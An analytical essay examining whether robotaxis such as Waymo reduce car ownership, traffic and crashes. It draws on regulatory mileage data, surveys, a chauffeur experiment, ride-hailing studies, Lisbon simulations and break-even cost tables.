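In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim (2026) added up the figures Waymo files every quarter with California's Public Utilities Commission. They cover 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles from August 2023 to December 2025. The companies redact much of what they file, but the monthly totals are public. These totals separate the miles a car drives while waiting for a request, on the way to a pick-up, and with a passenger.

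Waymo's cars had passengers on board for only 53.6% of the miles they drove. The share was 36% in the first month, rose as the service grew, and levelled off at 55 to 57% from mid-2025, although trips grew by about 15% a month throughout. As the service grew, empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 at the start to 2.8 at the end of 2025, and the cars spent less time waiting between passengers. In human-driven ride-hailing, an estimated 40% or more of miles are also empty.

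If 53.6% of miles driven carry a passenger, each mile a passenger travels takes almost 1.9 miles of driving. A household that sold its car and made the same trips by Waymo would therefore cause nearly twice as much driving, although it would free a parking space.

These totals count trips and passengers, so they can't show whether anyone sold a car.

### Nobody has properly counted the cars

No published study measures car ownership among robotaxi users well. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* comes closest. It reports that car ownership in San Francisco has stayed at around 70% since around 2000, and concludes that Waymo hasn't meaningfully reduced ownership where it operates.

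That is probably true so far, but it is weak evidence about what robotaxis could do. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox had fewer than 4,000 robotaxis between them when the article appeared, in a country with 285 million registered vehicles. Even if each robotaxi had replaced ten private cars, the national total would have fallen by about 0.014%.

A figure for households with at least one car also wouldn't show the change that seems most likely, which is households going from several cars to one. Tal Zarsky, reviewing *Regulating Robotaxis* for the law journal Jotwell, thinks few people will give up cars completely, partly because they want one for emergencies such as floods. Zarsky expects that households with several cars may keep just one.

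Surveys, by contrast, do reach robotaxi riders, but very few of them. Only 5% of American adults had ever ridden in a driverless car by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports on a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 people in Los Angeles County, of whom 5%, or about 64, had recently used a driverless ride service. If one in twenty of those riders had given up a car, the survey would have included only about three such people.

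Most people in Los Angeles County couldn't have relied on Waymo. It didn't serve the major airports, the San Fernando Valley or most of the rest of the county, according to the local news site LAist.

Early robotaxi users are also unusual. The data firm YipitData followed 268 established Uber customers who started using Waymo in the second half of 2025. Before that, they had taken 72% more Uber trips than customers who never tried Waymo. People who use Uber a lot may already own fewer cars, so a survey finding low ownership among Waymo's passengers wouldn't prove that Waymo was the reason. Even these heavy users had averaged only 18.6 Uber trips in six months, about one every ten days, so most of them must have had some other way of getting around.

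The research company JD Power has added questions about car ownership to its 2026 robotaxi study, which covers six cities. The answers will be useful, but people who say they might sell a car often keep it.

A better study would follow the same households for a year or two, some just inside the area where Waymo is about to start service and some just outside it. If 5% of the households outside gave up a car in a year and 7% of those inside did, researchers would need about 2,200 households in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. California could easily afford a study of that size and could do much of it with its own vehicle registration records.

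### A chauffeur instead of a computer

Older experiments offer some indirect evidence, including on what people might do if they owned a self-driving car. In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) gave 43 households around Sacramento a free chauffeur for 60 hours a week, most for one week and nine for two, between August 2019 and March 2020. The chauffeur drove the household's own car and, like a self-driving car, could run errands or take the car home without passengers. The household still paid for fuel, tolls and parking.

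Total miles rose by 60%. Just under half of the extra miles came from trips with only the chauffeur in the car, mostly to pick somebody up or to go home after dropping them off. Trips by public transport fell by 70% and cycling by 38%. Some effects were larger in an earlier pilot with 13 households in the San Francisco Bay Area, where trips of more than 20 miles rose by 91%, compared with 75% in Sacramento.

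Some of this extra travel did people a lot of good. Retired households increased their miles by 121%, and older and disabled participants said they could finally go out at night or travel further. Averages that count all extra miles as a harm leave out these benefits.

The result is only a rough guide to the future. Most invited households didn't take part, 88% of the participants had a degree, and having a chauffeur for only a week gave people a reason to use the service as much as they could. On the other hand, some people may have felt awkward about sending a driver on a trivial errand, and nobody had time to move further from work, a change that could add many more miles.

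Miles driven in the household's other cars fell by 53%, which suggests that a family with two cars might manage with one that drives itself. In the Sacramento region, 62.5% of households have at least two vehicles. So self-driving technology could reduce the number of private cars while increasing driving, and a government that wanted less traffic couldn't judge its success by counting cars.

### What happened when Uber and Lyft arrived

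Uber once promised to end car ownership. *The impact of Uber and Lyft on vehicle ownership, fuel economy* (Ward, Michalek and colleagues, 2020) examines how ownership changed in American cities between 2011 and 2017. Uber and Lyft entered 224 urban areas at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in ownership in each area after entry with the change over the same period in similar areas that didn't yet have the service.

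Vehicle registrations per person rose by 0.7% on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.3%. Registrations fell significantly in 38 urban areas and rose significantly in 58, with estimates ranging from an 11% fall in Redding, California, to a 15.7% rise in Gainesville, Florida. When the researchers grouped the data by state instead of by urban area, the average effect became negative. This change of sign is a reason for caution about the result, but it is still good evidence that ride-hailing didn't cause large numbers of people to give up their cars.

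Robotaxis could reduce car ownership even if Uber and Lyft increased it. Jeremy Michalek, one of the study's researchers, suggests in *When Uber and Lyft enter cities, vehicle ownership increases* (2021) that people who bought cars to drive for Uber and Lyft may have outnumbered passengers who got rid of theirs. Suppose a city has 100,000 cars, 2,000 people buy one to work for Uber, and 1,300 passengers sell theirs. Registrations rise by 0.7%, as the study found. With robotaxis, nobody buys a car to become a driver, so if the same passengers sold theirs, registrations would fall by 1.3%, minus whatever the company's fleet adds. Nobody knows how many people actually bought or sold cars, but the study probably understates how many cars robotaxis would replace.

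Michalek also thinks that families use ride-hailing less because they have to bring a car seat, and a robotaxi doesn't solve that problem.

### Why a simulated Lisbon needs so few cars

Simulations give a very different impression. In International Transport Forum's *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015), a fleet of shared self-driving cars replaces every car and bus trip in Lisbon. These are the results for an ordinary weekday, compared with the city's 203,000 cars at the time:

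| Scenario | Cars needed | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers share rides, metro still runs | 10% | +6% |
| One party per car, no metro | 23% | +89% |
| Half of motorised trips stay in private cars | 78 to 107% | +30 to +91% |

The simulation assigns trips by rule, and nobody in it can choose to keep a car. People walk if the distance is under a kilometre, take the metro if it is convenient, and otherwise use the shared fleet, with a car assumed to arrive within about five minutes. The simulation therefore shows how few cars would be enough if everyone gave theirs up, whereas Ward and colleagues studied what people did when they had a choice.

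The last row of the table accounts for much of the disagreement. Even with half of these trips in the shared fleet, Lisbon would need nearly as many cars as before, and in some versions more. This is partly because the model moves some bus passengers into private cars, and partly because a household needs its car unless robotaxis can cover all of its trips. If someone makes four trips a day and each has an even chance of being by robotaxi, their car can stay at home all day on only one day in sixteen.

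The smallest fleet also relies on strangers riding together. Waymo's trips in California carried about 1.4 passengers on average, which Abdelhalim takes as a sign that people have little interest in sharing rides. A real robotaxi city would probably resemble the second row more than the first.

The simulation and the observations could both be right, because they describe different stages of adoption. People may keep their cars for years while robotaxis are expensive and service is patchy, then give up those cars fairly quickly once robotaxis can handle nearly all their trips. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Walker Smith and Wansley answer "Maybe" to the question of whether robotaxis will replace the personal car, and the evidence supports little more than that.

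### What a household would save

Price is the most obvious reason to keep a car. In 2025 the ride-comparison app Obi found that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20 on average. Based on Abdelhalim's totals, the average trip covered about 3.4 miles with a passenger, so Waymo charged roughly $6 a mile. The fare and distance come from different samples, and fares may have changed since. AAA, the American motoring organisation, estimated that a new car cost 77 cents a mile in 2025 if its owner drove 15,000 miles a year.

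But the average cost per mile is the wrong figure for somebody deciding whether to sell a car, because much of the cost of owning one doesn't depend on how far it goes. Suppose a new car costs $7,800 a year in insurance, lost value and other fixed costs, plus 25 cents a mile to run, which roughly matches AAA's total. An older car might have fixed costs of $3,000. A household would save money by switching entirely to robotaxis if it drove less than this each year:

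| Robotaxi fare per mile | Owner of a new car | Owner of an older car |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1,360 miles | 520 miles |
| $3 | 2,840 miles | 1,090 miles |
| $2 | 4,460 miles | 1,710 miles |
| $1 | 10,400 miles | 4,000 miles |

At $6 a mile, only people who drive less than about 26 miles a week would save money by giving up a new car. The fare would have to fall to about $1 a mile for someone who drives 10,000 miles a year to break even. Most American cars are old enough that the right-hand column is a better guide. For a city driver who also pays $300 a month to park a new car, the break-even distance at $6 a mile rises from 1,360 miles a year to 1,980.

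Once a household has paid the fixed costs of owning a car, driving it another mile costs about 25 cents, compared with $6 in a robotaxi. So it makes sense for car owners to take a robotaxi to a bar or an expensive part of town and drive everywhere else. This could explain how Waymo is popular in San Francisco while car ownership stays the same.

A tax on ownership would raise the fixed cost of having a car and make switching worthwhile for more people. But it could backfire if the robotaxi service relies on privately owned cars. *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026) models a market in which owners of self-driving cars rent them out when not using them, as Tesla plans to let its customers do. In the model, a tax generally reduces ownership, but it also leaves fewer cars to rent. At one point the service gets worse so quickly that ownership ends up slightly higher than with no tax. Limits on how long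 owners can rent out their cars often have a similar drawback. This is only theory, but it is a good reason not to tax ownership heavily before a company fleet can meet the demand.

### How much extra driving would cancel the benefit?

Cheap robotaxis could also lead people to travel more. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) gives this as the main reason for doubting that safer trips would mean fewer deaths. If self-driving cars are 20% safer and total driving rises by 30%, crashes increase by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. In the article, the safety engineer Philip Koopman says that countries should count road deaths per person, not per mile.

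The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on the 20% figure. If self-driving cars have a fraction *s* fewer crashes per mile, driving has to grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to cancel the benefit. It would have to grow by 25% to cancel a 20% reduction in crashes, and double to cancel a 50% reduction. With Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, people would have to drive more than five times as much.

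This is how total crashes would change if self-driving cars replaced all human driving, using Zipper's example and the larger increases from Sacramento and Lisbon:

| Extra driving | Cars 20% safer | Cars 68% safer | Cars 82% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (Zipper's example) | +4% | −58% | −77% |
| 60% (Sacramento chauffeurs) | +28% | −49% | −71% |
| 89% (Lisbon, no shared rides or metro) | +51% | −40% | −66% |

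Extra driving would reduce the safety benefit of cars as safe as Waymo's, but would not come close to cancelling it. In 2015, the International Transport Forum similarly expected fewer and less severe crashes despite the extra travel.

Zipper has a stronger point about where robotaxi passengers come from. Someone who switches from a train to a robotaxi adds risk, because trains are very safe. But as with Washington's proposed fleet cap, total injury crashes fall if at least about a third of robotaxi passenger miles replace human driving. If they replace Uber trips, a fifth is enough, because Uber drivers also drive many miles without passengers. YipitData found that early Waymo customers were heavy Uber users, which suggests that the real share is well above both figures.

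City injury totals can't yet show whether robotaxis reduce injuries. The New Republic reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, an increase of 0.4%, though the article gives it as 2.6%. If all of Waymo's passengers in California would otherwise have driven, its cars prevented roughly 50 injury crashes a year across the state, too few to distinguish from normal variation in one city's total.

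Waymo's record on deaths is harder to judge. Zipper reports that its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes over 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either, and quotes a researcher who considers that worse than the American average. Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* that this compares the number of Waymo vehicles in fatal crashes with the number of people killed in crashes nationally. When vehicles in fatal crashes are counted for both, human drivers are involved in one about every 56 million miles and Waymo was involved in one about every 64 million. In one of Waymo's two crashes, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit the rider.

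Piper is right about the comparison. Given those two crashes, at least two of the three severe crashes in Waymo's record up to June 2026 were probably fatal, compared with about six expected for human drivers. Doubling total driving would not cancel a reduction from six to two or three, but the reduction could be partly luck because there were so few crashes. No plausible amount of extra travel would cancel Waymo's advantage in serious injuries.

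Piper accepts that extra traffic and lost train passengers are valid concerns, but treats them as a separate question from whether Waymo's cars are safe. That is reasonable when a city is deciding whether to allow Waymo. But a government that wanted to move people out of private cars would have to consider them along with safety, because its policy would change how far people travel and what transport they use.

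It would also have to consider cheaper measures. Zipper points out that Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. Local leaders credited lower speed limits, wider pavements, stricter enforcement and higher charges for cars. Piper answers that robotaxis cost taxpayers nothing, so a city can have both robotaxis and wider pavements.

Extra driving matters most for personal self-driving cars, because nobody has measured how safe they would be. If their owners drove 60% more, as in Sacramento, the cars would need to have at least 37.5% fewer crashes per mile than the average driver to keep total crashes from rising.

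Robotaxis also add miles, because they drive some of them empty. On the Sacramento figures, a household that used to drive 10,000 miles a year would drive 16,000 with its own self-driving car. If it sold the car and made its original trips by Waymo, the robotaxis would drive about 18,700 miles. Switching to robotaxis would therefore reduce traffic, compared with owning a self-driving car, only if the household also cut its original travel by about 14%. It surely would if robotaxis charged $6 a mile, but it might not if they charged $1.
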